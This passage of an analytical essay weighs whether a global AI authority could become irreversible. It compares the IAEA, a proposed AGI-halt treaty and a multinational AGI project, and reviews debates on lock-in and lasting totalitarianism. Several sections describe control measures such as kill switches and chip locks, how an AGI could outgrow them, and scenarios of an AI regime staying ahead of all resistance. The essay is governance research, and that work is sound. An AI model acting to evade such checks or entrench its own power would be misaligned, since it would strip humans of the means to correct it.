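| Exit | Written notice, after the Statute's first five years or on refusing an amendment | Twelve months' notice, and the leaving state gives up its large chip clusters | None |
| Amendment | Two thirds of votes cast, then acceptance by two thirds of all members | Agreement between the United States and China, the first members of the Executive Council | Two thirds of votes, weighted by investment |
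| Duration | None stated | Unlimited | Interim, with new terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |
| Funding | Compulsory contributions from members | Contributions from Executive Council members | Investment, with profits shared among investors |
| Enforcement | Withdrawal of help, suspension, report to the UN Security Council | Sanctions, sabotage and military strikes by states | Exclusion from AI-related trade |

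**The inspectorate.** Under the IAEA's Statute, its inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data", but only for the agency's own projects and activities that governments have asked it to inspect. If inspectors find a violation, the agency's board can demand a remedy, stop assistance, ask for the agency's materials back and report the matter to the Security Council, but the agency has no force of its own. Members approve the budget by a two-thirds vote, unsettled disputes go to the International Court of Justice, and the Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. An AI inspectorate on this model would be unlikely to become unchallengeable.

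Its rules would be fairly hard to change, though no single state could veto an amendment. IAEA members have enlarged the agency's board by amendment (reproduced in IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1971). The members' conference approved another enlargement in 1999, but it still lacked enough acceptances 25 years later. A government that dislikes an amendment can leave instead of accepting it.

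Such an inspectorate could become irreversible mainly by surviving. The Statute has no end date and no procedure for closing the agency, and large technical bodies with global membership tend to last. That danger is mild when any member can withdraw. A more likely problem is that an AI inspectorate would find a forbidden training run, report it, and then have to wait while governments argued.

**The halt.** Scher and colleagues want enforcement that can't fail in this way, because a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A technical body would track chips and monitor their use. It could hardly become an independent power, because it would have no army, and the United States and China would set its budget, could each veto its decisions, and could together dismiss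 its head. The states would carry out "Protective Actions", which range from hacking to air strikes on data centres.

For most countries the rules would be close to fixed. The two governments could agree to amend the agreement for everyone, but other members could only recommend changes, which the Executive Council could ignore. Scher and colleagues comment that major revisions would need "substantial support from the parties", but the amendment clause requires only the council's consensus. Either government could also keep the halt in place forever by refusing to lift it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, such as a research field with years of success at making AI systems safe, but the clause on duration doesn't mention any.

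The limits would sometimes have to change to keep preventing the same AI systems. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. If the draft's ban on such research failed completely, after five years a developer could do with 10^24 operations what once took 243 times as many. A fixed limit would then allow the systems it was meant to prevent. The draft therefore lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, for thirty days unless the council extends the change.

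The rules would still constrain a state that left. In its last year as a member, it would have to hand over or disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster more powerful than 16 high-end chips (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025). After it left, other states could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence, and members would have promised not to retaliate against the attackers. As long as the United States and China agreed, few countries could resist them. So the draft risks giving these two governments joint power that most others can't challenge, as well as fixing the rules for everyone else.

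But the two would still check each other, because each would keep its own intelligence services and army. If they quarrelled, the agreement might end as the missile treaty did. The halt would also guard against the most extreme forms of irreversibility, because nobody could build the AGI needed to keep a constitution in force for a million years.

Forethought proposes a joint project in which a coalition of governments would deliberately build that AGI. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. Forethought wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. If the project succeeded, that monopoly could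 also give it unchallengeable power.

Most of the safeguards are meant to stop one country from taking over. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the project's limits, and 23% would be for sale to new members, including companies. Members would vote in proportion to their shares, except companies, which would have no vote. Major decisions, including treaty amendments, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

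The draft treaty omits the requirement for the founders' agreement. Without it, the other countries could never amend the treaty against American wishes, because they would have at most 48% of the votes, but the United States might be able to amend it alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over the two thirds needed. The same would be true at the start, before any of the 23% was sold, if unsold shares didn't count. If the founders' rule were restored, the United States would need at least five other countries to agree.

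MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that requiring several governments to agree makes autocracy less likely. They suppose that each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If the United States can act alone, the chance is 20%, but if four leaders have to cooperate, it falls to 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16%. The lower figure is correct only if the leaders' intentions are independent, and a war or a persuasive AI adviser could influence all of them at once. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader of the post, raised the related worry that a single global system might have a single point of failure, and urged designers to prepare for failures that happen together.

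Forethought also proposes physical safeguards that the draft treaty leaves out. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted AGI model, and two thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt it. These measures would give governments a way to act against a project that ignored their votes, but half of the computing power would still be in the United States. The IAEA's Statute, by contrast, requires the agency to spread out the nuclear material it stores so that no country has a large concentration.

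The interim status is the main protection against fixed rules. Forethought wants to avoid settling major questions before people have had time to think about them. For example, it prefers fixed voting shares because a rule of one person, one vote would reward whichever country created digital citizens fastest. But fixed shares could become wildly unfair as populations changed, so the members would need to revise them.

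### An expiry date nobody can enforce

If the project built AGI in 2032, the draft treaty would require definitive arrangements by 2037. If it built AGI in 2044, the deadline would be 2045. An expert committee could decide whether AGI had arrived, and the 2045 date would prevent a dispute over that question from delaying the deadline indefinitely. But the draft has no rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a deal, and no clause that lets members withdraw. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually can't leave a treaty that lacks such a clause unless the parties meant to allow it.

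Better drafting could fix these gaps by making the treaty lapse automatically and giving members a right to leave on the same day. Members would then be legally free to train large models, but the data centres, the AGI and any robots it had built would remain with whoever controlled them. If the project could stop every rival by then, members could not use their new freedom. The lapse might even remove a restraint, because the voting rules and the promise to respect other countries' sovereignty would expire with the rest of the treaty.

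An expiry date gives members a chance to bargain only if they can still withhold something the organization needs. When Intelsat's interim terms came up for renegotiation, its American manager still needed the other members, because an international call by satellite requires a ground station at each end. An AGI project might need its members less every year. Suppose they supply 80% of its chips when it builds AGI, and the project then halves that share each year by making its own. Threatening to stop supplying chips would still give them leverage after one year, when their share is 40%, but very little after five years, when the terms expire and their share is 2.5%.

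Forethought gives a good reason for waiting, which is that AGI could help people design better institutions. But it would also help the project manage without its members. If an intelligence explosion took only months, the members could lose their leverage years before the talks were due to end.

Hardware could make an expiry date harder to ignore. Scher and colleagues mention chips with locks that need continued approval from several countries, as a way to discourage states from leaving their agreement. Founders of an AGI project could use similar locks so that its chips stopped working unless, say, six of the nine governments renewed their approval every three months. The arrangement would expire without anyone having to persuade or defeat the project. The locks would no longer enforce the expiry date once the project had enough chips without them, and a kill switch would fail once the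 AGI could run in a data centre that didn't have one. The founders would therefore have to inspect new chip factories as carefully as the AGI itself, and finish renegotiating while it still ran only on machines they could turn off.

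## Where skeptics and worriers talk past each other

People who argue about whether a global authority could last forever seldom have to be as exact as treaty drafters, who must say which terms expire. A skeptic can therefore refute a claim that no worrier made, and a worrier can reply with evidence for a different claim. The best-known exchanges are about fixed values or a world tyranny, but the same arguments apply to an authority over AI.

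### Immortal firms and changing values

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* the day it came out in August 2022, in a post on the blog Overcoming Bias titled *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He agreed with most of the book, but not with what MacAskill wrote about lock-in.

In the passages Hanson quotes, MacAskill argues that AGI could last indefinitely because it would be software, which people could copy exactly and move to new machines. Its makers could give it goals close to their own. A company or international body that controlled AGI might become as powerful as the East India Company, which once ruled large parts of India. If one set of values prevailed everywhere, no rival values would be left to displace it, and it could last as long as civilisation.

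Hanson objects that immortality is not enough to produce fixed values or a takeover. Firms, clubs, cities and nations seem to him "roughly immortal", yet their values often change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but programmers keep changing what it does. As for takeovers, biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria constantly compete with one another.

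The firms and cities are good evidence against the argument that an authority's rules will never change because the authority will never die. But they don't bear on whether anyone could challenge its power. Suppose one company has owned a country's entire water supply since 1850. Its founders shut off the water on Sundays for religious reasons, while its present directors care only about dividends. The company's values have changed completely, but its customers still can't buy water from anyone else.

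"Roughly immortal" is also an odd description of firms, which often fail, and of international organisations, some of which governments have closed. Hanson may mean that they don't become more likely to fail as they age. In another post on the same blog, *Will World Government Rot?*, he cites research in which a firm's chance of dying did not seem to depend on its age. But a firm with a constant risk of dying can still be expected to fail eventually.

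MacAskill could reply that firms change their values because founders retire, new staff bring new ideas, and competitors force them to adapt. An institution with AGI staff, a stored copy of its first AGI and no competitors would face none of these pressures. Hanson answers that such an institution would need AGIs with a special "value modularity", which would keep their goals separate from everything else about them. He sees many good reasons to doubt that they will have it.

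His remarks on ageing software suggest one such reason. Programmers add features haphazardly, parts that used to be separate become entangled, and each change takes more work than the last. Eventually the owners throw the program away and write a new one. If an AGI's goals became entangled with its knowledge in the same way, nobody could update the knowledge and be sure the goals hadn't changed. Hanson and MacAskill really disagree about this, and their disagreement can't be settled from the history of firms.

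Worriers can also use the comparison with software. An ageing program gets harder to change before anyone replaces it, and Hanson thinks legal systems do too. A decaying world authority might therefore have nearly fixed rules for its last two centuries. A program ends because its owner can get another one, but if no outsider could replace the authority, it might decay for a long time without ending. Hanson points out that empires have consistently risen and fallen, but most had neighbours or rebels ready to take over.

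### Doubts about how anyone would get the power

Hanson's other objection does concern power. He thinks MacAskill's argument requires someone with stable values to take over the world, and that only one scenario in the book seems able to produce this. In that scenario, which Nick Bostrom made famous, a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined. Hanson calls this "foom" and has argued against it for years. MacAskill says slower takeovers, or takeovers by many AIs, are also possible, but Hanson complains that MacAskill doesn't show how they would lead to permanent rule.

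Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is an objection to the word "forever", but it would be no comfort to anyone living under the regime in its first million years.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, also criticizes the account of how the power would arise. He notes that MacAskill cites *AGI and Lock-in*, in which a large majority of the world's powers agree to found and arm an institution. Schliesser finds it utopian to expect this of great powers under the stress of climate change. He thinks the danger would come only after something close to world peace.

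This is a strong objection to an armed global AI authority, which would need that kind of agreement. It is weaker against a more modest body, since the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. It also doesn't apply if a single AGI project overtakes everyone else without their agreement. Neither Hanson's doubts nor Schliesser's bear on how long the power would last, because the argument that a dominant institution could stay dominant assumes it has already become dominant.

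Hanson himself worries about regulators. MacAskill suggests international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a firm from dominating its market. He also wants a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what a good society would be. He admits that locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in is paradoxical. Hanson thinks MacAskill has underestimated the danger that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations might impose lasting values of its own. He guesses that the world's values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition.

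Either side of the argument about a global AI authority could quote Hanson. In the post on rot, he warns that global governance may decay and that it raises the risk of a totalitarian regime "well-entrenched against resistance". The two warnings are compatible, because a body that will eventually fail can still be impossible to remove until then.

Hanson separates power from values even more clearly in *Beware Competent World Govt*, which describes a government that could stay in charge while almost everything else about its society changed. He thinks a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long, because such governments get less competent as they get larger. But he worries about futarchy, his own proposal, in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. If a world futarchy had the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while keeping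 its residents happy, he thinks it might be good at preventing rivals even as the culture under it drifted comfortably towards extinction.

### Must a lasting tyranny be brittle?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that a permanent global tyranny is possible. He asked how any species that reproduces could live under one for more than a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years. Any inherited trait that helped people have children under the regime would spread, including traits that helped them resist or subvert it. The rulers would change as well, even in a dynasty meant to last forever, because the children of exceptional people tend to be less exceptional and some of them choose their spouses poorly.

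When others answered that the ruler might be an AI, Miller replied that an AI with fixed values and priorities would be static and brittle. Its subjects would eventually stumble on tricks it couldn't counter, just as gazelles would escape a cheetah that never adapted to their new ways of dodging. An AI that kept adapting its values might stay ahead of its subjects, but then its goals and the nature of the oppression would not be permanent.

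The second half of this argument is a major concession, because an AI that always adapts faster than its subjects can resist has unchallengeable power for as long as it stays ahead, even if its policies change. If it were still oppressing people after centuries, a change in its reasons would be little comfort to them.

The first half assumes that an AI's aims and methods must be fixed together. A regime could keep the single aim of staying in charge while changing everything it does to achieve it. The immune system in Miller's example of a virus that fails to adapt has a fixed aim and changing methods. It keeps making new antibodies and has defended bodies for hundreds of millions of years. Someone replying to Miller pointed out that multicellular organisms have also controlled their own cells for that long, although some cells still escape this control and become cancers.

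Miller's argument is strong against human dynasties and against any regime whose methods are fixed, such as one that relies on surveillance software nobody updates. Miller and Hanson also both arrive at a harder question, still open, of whether a system that keeps learning can keep its goals. Suppose AI systems copy themselves with small differences, and the ones that grab more resources make more copies. Over time, those systems would fill the population, whatever the founders wanted. The founders could try to prevent this by checking every copy against a stored original. Miller thinks that any system able to re-engineer itself, including its values, would change significantly over thousands of years.

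Selection could also work between institutions. A reader of *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of *Persistent Path-Dependence* for Forethought, asked what would happen if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought indefinitely. The winners might be the ones that changed. But this pressure to change would disappear in the case people fear most, where one institution defeats all the others.

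Genetic evolution is also slow. If a human generation takes 25 years, an AI that revised its methods once a week would make 1,300 revisions in that time. Human ingenuity is faster, and someone could invent a new way to hide from a camera in an afternoon, but that gives no reason to think that natural selection will eventually favour the rebels. Those who replied to Miller also imagined rulers who engineered people to be docile, or sterilised everyone and raised children in artificial wombs.

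Miller asked why a powerful AI would bother to rule people. It could automate any work it needed, so it would have no use for docile subjects. He concluded that the real danger from such an AI is extinction, not endless tyranny. This is a good objection to stories in which machines farm human beings, but it matters less for a global AI authority, which might enforce a ban on AGI for a very long time without needing anything from the people it governed.

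### Changing policies under one party

The same discussion turned into an argument about China. Miller suspected that many people who fear a permanent tyranny are picturing the Chinese state with better AI, and he thought they misunderstood its history. In his view, the Chinese Communist Party has been more flexible over the past century than most liberal democracies. It went from Mao's control of the economy and the Cultural Revolution to Deng's market reforms, and later to more assertive nationalism under Xi. Western democracies, he said, rarely depart from the consensus that followed the Second World War.

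Another participant called this very misinformed, writing that the Party does change, "but not its underlying logic of unlimited power". The participant then listed what people in China had suffered as a result of the changes, including famines, purges, labour camps and the shooting of students.

Miller was talking about policies and the critic was talking about power, so both could be right. Miller himself said that the Party's policies change dramatically while it remains in power. In 1985, the changes since Mao mattered to someone who wanted to open a factory, but someone who wanted to found an opposition party still faced the same ruling party.

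The reforms may also have helped the Party last by making the country richer. If so, a change of policy isn't a sign that a regime is about to lose power, and a worrier could cite the same reforms as evidence of how a regime survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan draws the line elsewhere. He wrote for Econlib in 2005 that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last very long. One of his examples is China, where Deng let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death. For Caplan, the decisive change came when the government loosened its control over daily life, even though the Party has governed continuously since 1949. None of the three descriptions amounts to unchallengeable global power, because other countries can still restrain China.

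### From stored values to lasting control

Worriers also make unsupported leaps. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, accepts the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* that error correction and widely scattered copies could preserve an AI's values for a very long time. The group then concludes that a digital entity in charge of some domain "can preserve its control in its exact state without error in perpetuity".

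But error correction protects information, and control also depends on what other people can do. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised and simplified, and Hanson notes that Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. By then Justinian's empire had been gone for more than three centuries. The Ottoman army had conquered Constantinople, and perfect copies of the legal code would not have prevented that.

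*AGI and Lock-in* makes the more careful claim that institutions could easily become so stable that only worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action could interrupt them, such as an invasion, a rebellion or a change of heart by someone who holds the passwords. Formation Research repeats the exception for intelligent action, and one of its scenarios assumes an AI that competently prevents interference. The conclusion about control depends on that assumption, so someone who doubts it can accept everything the group says about error correction without accepting the conclusion.

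A reader could make the same mistake with MacAskill's summary. Of the four steps towards an AGI-enforced constitution, only the second, which gives the AGI the means of enforcement, concerns power. The summary covers this step in one line, but carrying it out might require decades of diplomacy or a war. The stored copies are easy to remember because the idea is clever. They would help keep the rules fixed, but the AGI would need other means to defeat any opponents.

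Stephen Clare makes a similar jump near the start of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He writes that because AI systems don't die, someone could use them to lock in an unchanging regime for millennia. Hanson's examples of firms and cities are a fair answer to that claim, but not to the rest of the article, where Clare considers how AI might help a regime defeat foreign enemies, crush resistance at home and survive the death of its leader.

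### From strict controls to permanent rule

Another leap starts from control of computer chips. A specialist who helped advise the US government on AI chip exports argues that a worldwide regime to control computing power would have to be draconian. AI chips are harder to police than uranium, which supporters of such a regime often cite as a model. Uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can track it without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. The specialist spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

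That is a serious argument about how intrusive the controls would be. The specialist then warns that the controls would create a substantial risk of a permanent authoritarian society, which is a claim about who would hold power and for how long. Intrusive controls can end, as they did in Britain. The government rationed food from 1940 and decided how much butter each household could buy. Voters replaced the government in 1951, and rationing ended three years later. Ministers controlled food, which everybody needed, but this did not enable them to stop an election.

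Chips could give their controllers more power than butter did, because AI can run surveillance and weapons. The danger would be greatest if the controllers kept the best chips for themselves, and smaller if nobody, including the controllers, could train advanced AI. The specialist adds the premise that leaders are more likely to abuse such a regime while democracy is in decline in many countries. That makes it more likely that a faction will capture the controls and use them for its own ends. A worrier would still have to explain how the faction could use the chips to stay in power, and why no one could take the chips back.

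Another participant in the debate goes further, arguing that any government able to control AI must be strong enough to suppress all opposition, and even to win nuclear wars against larger countries. They reason that the non-proliferation treaty failed to stop North Korea, and that data centres are smaller than nuclear facilities. If they were right, a global AI authority would have unchallengeable power by definition. But an enforcer needs that much strength only if the great powers oppose it. If they want the controls, the great powers can enforce them on smaller countries and keep their own armies, and the authority will depend on them.

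### What two estimates measure

Caplan and Clare have both given numerical estimates of the danger. Caplan gave his in a chapter for a book on global catastrophes and quoted it on Econlib in 2008. The two were answering different questions, though their figures look far apart.

| | Caplan | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | A totalitarian government rules the world | A totalitarian regime dominates the world or a substantial part of it |
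| When it has to begin | Within a thousand years | Within roughly a century |
| How long it has to last | A thousand years or more | Indefinitely |
| Probability | 5% | 0.3% |

Clare reaches the lower figure by multiplying three estimates. He gives a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, will make it possible for rulers to entrench themselves permanently. If it does, he gives a 25% chance that someone will try. If someone tries, he gives a 5% chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The result is about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. 80,000 Hours summarises this as "below 1%" and stresses that all the inputs are very uncertain.

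Most of the gap comes from the different periods. If Caplan's 5% is spread evenly over a thousand years, the chance for any one century is about 0.5%. That reduces his figure from about sixteen times Clare's to less than twice Clare's. The risk may not be spread evenly, though, and someone who expects AGI soon might put most of it in this century. The two estimates also cover different outcomes. Clare includes a regime that entrenches itself in one large country, while Caplan counts only a regime that rules the world, even if it collapses after a thousand years.

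Estimates of the risk depend heavily on how much a regime would have to control. David Althaus, a researcher who has written about the dangers of malevolent leaders, reports that Clare's article put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the whole world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours revised the article after readers' comments, and its figure is now about ninety times higher. Althaus agrees that control of the whole world is very unlikely, but he thinks the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial fraction of the future and cause vast suffering is perhaps more than 1%.

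Part of his reason is a real disagreement with Clare, who expects other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus answers that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before 1945. He guesses that autocracies now control 20% to 25% of the world economy, and suggests that a coalition of them might keep a similar share of the future if it remained too difficult to attack.

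Clare's last step combines two senses of "irreversible". To succeed, a ruler has to become too strong for any rival and then keep that power indefinitely. One person might think that a ruler who tries has a 50% chance of becoming that strong and then a 10% chance of making it last. Another might reverse the two numbers. Both would agree with Clare's 5%, but the first would put the overall chance of unchallengeable power at about 3% and the second at about 0.6%. The first should work on preventing takeovers, while the second might worry more about what makes a takeover last.

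Neither figure measures the danger of founding a global AI authority. One of Clare's routes begins with international institutions that gain power and drift towards totalitarianism, but he doesn't say how much of the 0.3% it accounts for. Other routes, such as a dictator taking over one large country, don't require a global authority.

Caplan's estimate depends on the number of independent countries. According to the notes to Clare's article, it falls to 0.1% if that number does not decrease over the next thousand years, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. An AI authority would not abolish any country, so on a literal reading the lower figure applies. But if the authority could overrule governments on everything that mattered, the world would be more like one with a single country. People disagree about which reading is right, and the choice changes the estimate by a factor of 250.

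Caplan thinks the choice is serious. He warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He also says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

Both estimates leave out much of what people fear. Neither Caplan nor, presumably, Clare would count a regime that ruled the world brutally for three hundred years and then fell. Nor would they count a mild council that nobody could remove for ten thousand years, because it would not be totalitarian.

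How much the historical record supports a skeptic also depends on the length of time in question. The death rate of international organisations makes a life of millions of years look very unlikely for any ordinary body. But a body would have an even chance of lasting Caplan's thousand years if its yearly risk were about a tenth of the historical average, which isn't hard to imagine for an unusually strong one. A skeptic's argument that works well against *AGI and Lock-in* may therefore be weak against Caplan.

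### A test for verbal disagreement

A skeptic and a worrier can test whether they disagree about what is likely to happen or only about what "irreversible" means. Each restates their claim to specify what would stay in place, whose efforts to change it would fail, how long it would last and what reversing it would take. Each then gives a probability for both claims. If their probabilities for each claim are close, they were disagreeing only about the word.

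Suppose Ana opposes an AI licensing body because it would be irreversible, and Ben replies that no institution lasts forever. Ana may mean that for fifty years after the founding, no group of states outside the body's council will be able to make it grant a licence without going to war. Ben may mean that within five hundred years, the members will have closed the body by an ordinary vote or war will have destroyed it. Ana could easily think Ben's claim is 90% likely, since it hardly affects hers. If they both think hers is about 40% likely, they don't actually disagree. If Ana says 60% and Ben says 5% because he expects several countries to build their own chip factories, they disagree about chip factories and can look at the evidence.

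Skeptics might also expect the body to lose its legitimacy, or its council to split. Either would count against Ana's sentence only if it gave outsiders a way to force a licence through, for example because half the council took their side.

This test resolves most of the dispute about the Chinese Communist Party. Both sides would presumably expect the Party's economic policies to change within the next fifty years, and what Miller said is consistent with the Party being very hard to remove. They would still disagree about how harshly to judge the Party, which no forecast will settle.

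Hanson and MacAskill would still disagree after rewriting their claims. They differ on whether an AGI can keep its values for a very long time while it learns, and on whether one organisation could get far enough ahead to dominate the world. Evidence about the speed of AI research is relevant to the second question but hardly to the first.

The test fails if people combine the probability of one claim with the harm of another. Suppose a worrier thinks there is a 20% chance that an authority will be unchallengeable for fifty years and a 0.1% chance that it will be for a million years. If the worrier quotes the 20% and then describes the harm of a million years, the expected harm comes out two hundred times too high. A skeptic who dismisses fifty years of unchallengeable rule because a million years is so unlikely makes the opposite mistake.

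## Which sense carries the risk

To match each probability with the right harm, people have to know how much harm each kind of irreversibility could do. Unchallengeable power seems by far the worst, because a body that merely survives may do nothing, and a bad rule matters less if somebody can break it. The argument for this ranking is good, but parts of it are weak, and some writers place the main danger elsewhere.

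### The argument from lost correction

The argument has three premises:

1. Over a long enough period, any global AI authority is certain to make serious errors.
2. While outsiders keep the means to restrain or replace the authority, they can correct a bad body or a bad rule.
3. Only the loss of those means removes correction.

If all three are true, a surviving body and fixed rules are manageable problems. Governments that still had armies, money and chips could replace a corrupt inspectorate, as they replaced the League of Nations. They could also leave a harmful charter that nobody could amend, and sign another. But if they had lost those resources, they would have to live with whatever the authority got wrong.

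The first premise is closer to the truth over longer periods. If an authority has a 2% chance of making a serious error in any year, the chance of at least one is about 33% over twenty years and 87% over a century. Moral errors are harder to count because the people who make them rarely notice, and an authority's council could be just as sure of its own decency. MacAskill's main example of moral progress is the Quaker campaign against slavery, which Benjamin Lay helped to inspire. Many respectable Quakers owned slaves when Lay attacked the practice in the 1730s, and the Quakers disowned him in 1738. They took another twenty years to start disciplining members who bought and sold slaves.

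Lay's story also supports the second premise, since the Quakers could expel him but could not stop him from publishing. But outsiders make errors too. If an authority gets ten of a hundred licence decisions wrong, a world court might reverse eight of those ten but also nine of the ninety sound decisions. Two old errors would remain and the court would have added nine, making eleven. Outside correction helps only if the outsiders can tell good decisions from bad ones, or if they reserve their power for the gravest cases.

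The third premise is false as stated, because insiders can also correct errors. They may even be quicker, since an authority's own engineers would probably be the first to discover that its limit on computing was too loose. But insiders are bad at correcting errors that benefit them. If a council has reserved the best chips for its members' companies, it has little reason to regard this as an error. Outsiders are therefore most valuable for correcting self-serving errors, and insiders who are free to change the rules are most valuable for correcting honest ones. An unchallengeable authority whose AGI enforced an unamendable constitution would have no outsiders able to correct it and no insiders free to change its rules.

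The argument still gives a good reason to fear unchallengeable power more than fixed rules or bodies that refuse to close. Outsiders with enough power can get round either of those, but outsiders without it must rely on the people inside the authority to correct its errors. But this reasoning covers only errors that somebody notices in time, wants to correct and can organise to correct.

### When nobody can organise a correction

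Toby Ord divides dystopias from which humanity could never recover into three types according to who wants them, as the EA Forum's entry on dystopia explains. In an enforced dystopia, such as Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most people want the system, although it lacks most of what makes a civilisation worth having. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system, but it continues anyway.

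The entry illustrates the last type with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. A society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. All the citizens hate the system, but there is no dictator to overthrow, and anyone who stops the shocks or refuses to help with the killing will die.

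A treaty could work in a similar way. Suppose 150 governments ban AGI and promise to cut off trade with any country that breaks the ban or keeps trading with an offender. The treaty's secretariat has twelve staff and no weapons. Fifty years later, every government privately thinks the ban does more harm than good, but each is afraid to be the first to say so. The ban is very hard to escape even though the secretariat has no power over anyone.

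Defenders of the argument from lost correction could answer that these governments have lost the means of correction, because a coalition that can't form is not a feasible one. That is fair, but the conclusion would then be that the danger is the loss of correction, and that a powerful body is only one possible cause.

It is less clear that such a world would last. Neither of Alexander's rules forbids people to discuss new rules, so if the citizens could hold a secret ballot and publish the result, they might quickly abolish the system. The 150 governments could do the same at a conference. A reader of *multilateral lock in*, a post about whether competition between states could become permanent, raised a similar doubt, pointing out that European countries fought one another for centuries but most now cooperate in the European Union. The reader found it easier to see how a global autocracy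 could last, since it could use advanced surveillance and carefully control each transfer of power.

One continent's history is weak evidence, especially as the change took two world wars. But the contrast seems right, because an autocrat who benefits from a system will work to repair it, whereas nobody has much reason to repair a system that everyone hates.

Undesired dystopias are also an argument for having some global authority. A race to build dangerous AI could be such a dystopia if every competitor would rather stop but none dares to stop alone. An authority might allow them to stop together. Keeping the authority very weak to avoid an enforced dystopia could therefore leave the world in an undesired one.

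### When nobody wants a correction

MacAskill worries more about which values persist than about which regime does. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, he counts any method those values include for revising themselves as part of them. A government that lasted ten thousand years while its citizens kept improving their moral views might worry him less than a series of short-lived governments that shared a moral blind spot.

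An AI authority could have such a blind spot even if every outside check on it still worked. Suppose AI systems can suffer, but every government and nearly every voter is sure that they cannot. The authority licenses companies to run billions of these systems in misery. Courts could stop this, members could withhold money, and voters could elect other governments, but almost nobody sees a reason to.

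The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a desired dystopia that is almost the reverse. People gradually hand everything over to AI agents or digital copies of themselves. The world is full of brilliant activity, and its inhabitants insist their lives are worth living, but none of them turn out to be conscious, so no one enjoys those lives.

New generations have often replaced old views. MacAskill cites the idea, associated with the physicist Max Planck, that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. Moral progress may work the same way. If so, it could stop once people can choose the preferences of their children and of the AIs they create. People might also alter themselves. A zealot could choose to be unshakeably certain of a religion, and strong social pressure could push everyone to adopt a permanent horror of whatever opinions were then unacceptable.

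*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the world's values might stabilise by default, without a dictator, if four conditions held together. All the major technologies would already exist, and people would no longer die of old age. It would be easy to give an AI system any goal and have it keep that goal. And an AI's ultimate goals would make no difference to how well it competed, so no set of values would tend to drive out the others.

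Concentrated power makes uniform values more likely. MacAskill's model of an open-minded age is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed. Schliesser points out that this was also the Warring States period, and argues that the absence of an empire encourages a variety of values. He does not think war is necessary, since a division of labour or freedom of speech might also produce variety. MacAskill accepts part of the point about power, since he expects a world dictator to face little pressure to reflect.

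The two views can be combined, because MacAskill is ranking outcomes and the argument from lost correction is about how to avoid bad ones. Someone can believe that bad values are the worst thing that could persist, and that the best protection is to keep power divided so that people with other values can survive and argue.

They would conflict if an authority's founders thought they had found good values and wanted to secure them. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, quotes MacAskill as saying that "The key issue is which values will guide the future." MacAskill adds that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for open-minded and exploratory values, but that removing the risk of lock-in would be even better. Schliesser objects that MacAskill and his movement are presuming to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. Taking moral disagreement seriously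 would also mean tolerating people who are closed-minded and dislike moral experiments. Schliesser expects people to resist being drawn into aims they find repugnant. An authority that set out to spread good values would have to overcome that resistance, and the power to do so would also remove the best means of correcting the authority if its values turned out to be bad.

### When correction comes too late

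A ruler can do permanent harm in a short time. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It lasted twenty years and, according to MacAskill, killed about 200,000 of them. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Popes have since lost nearly all their political power, but this did not bring the Cathars back. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years before the Vietnamese army drove them out in January 1979. Their regime was reversible, but well over a million people had died by the time it fell.

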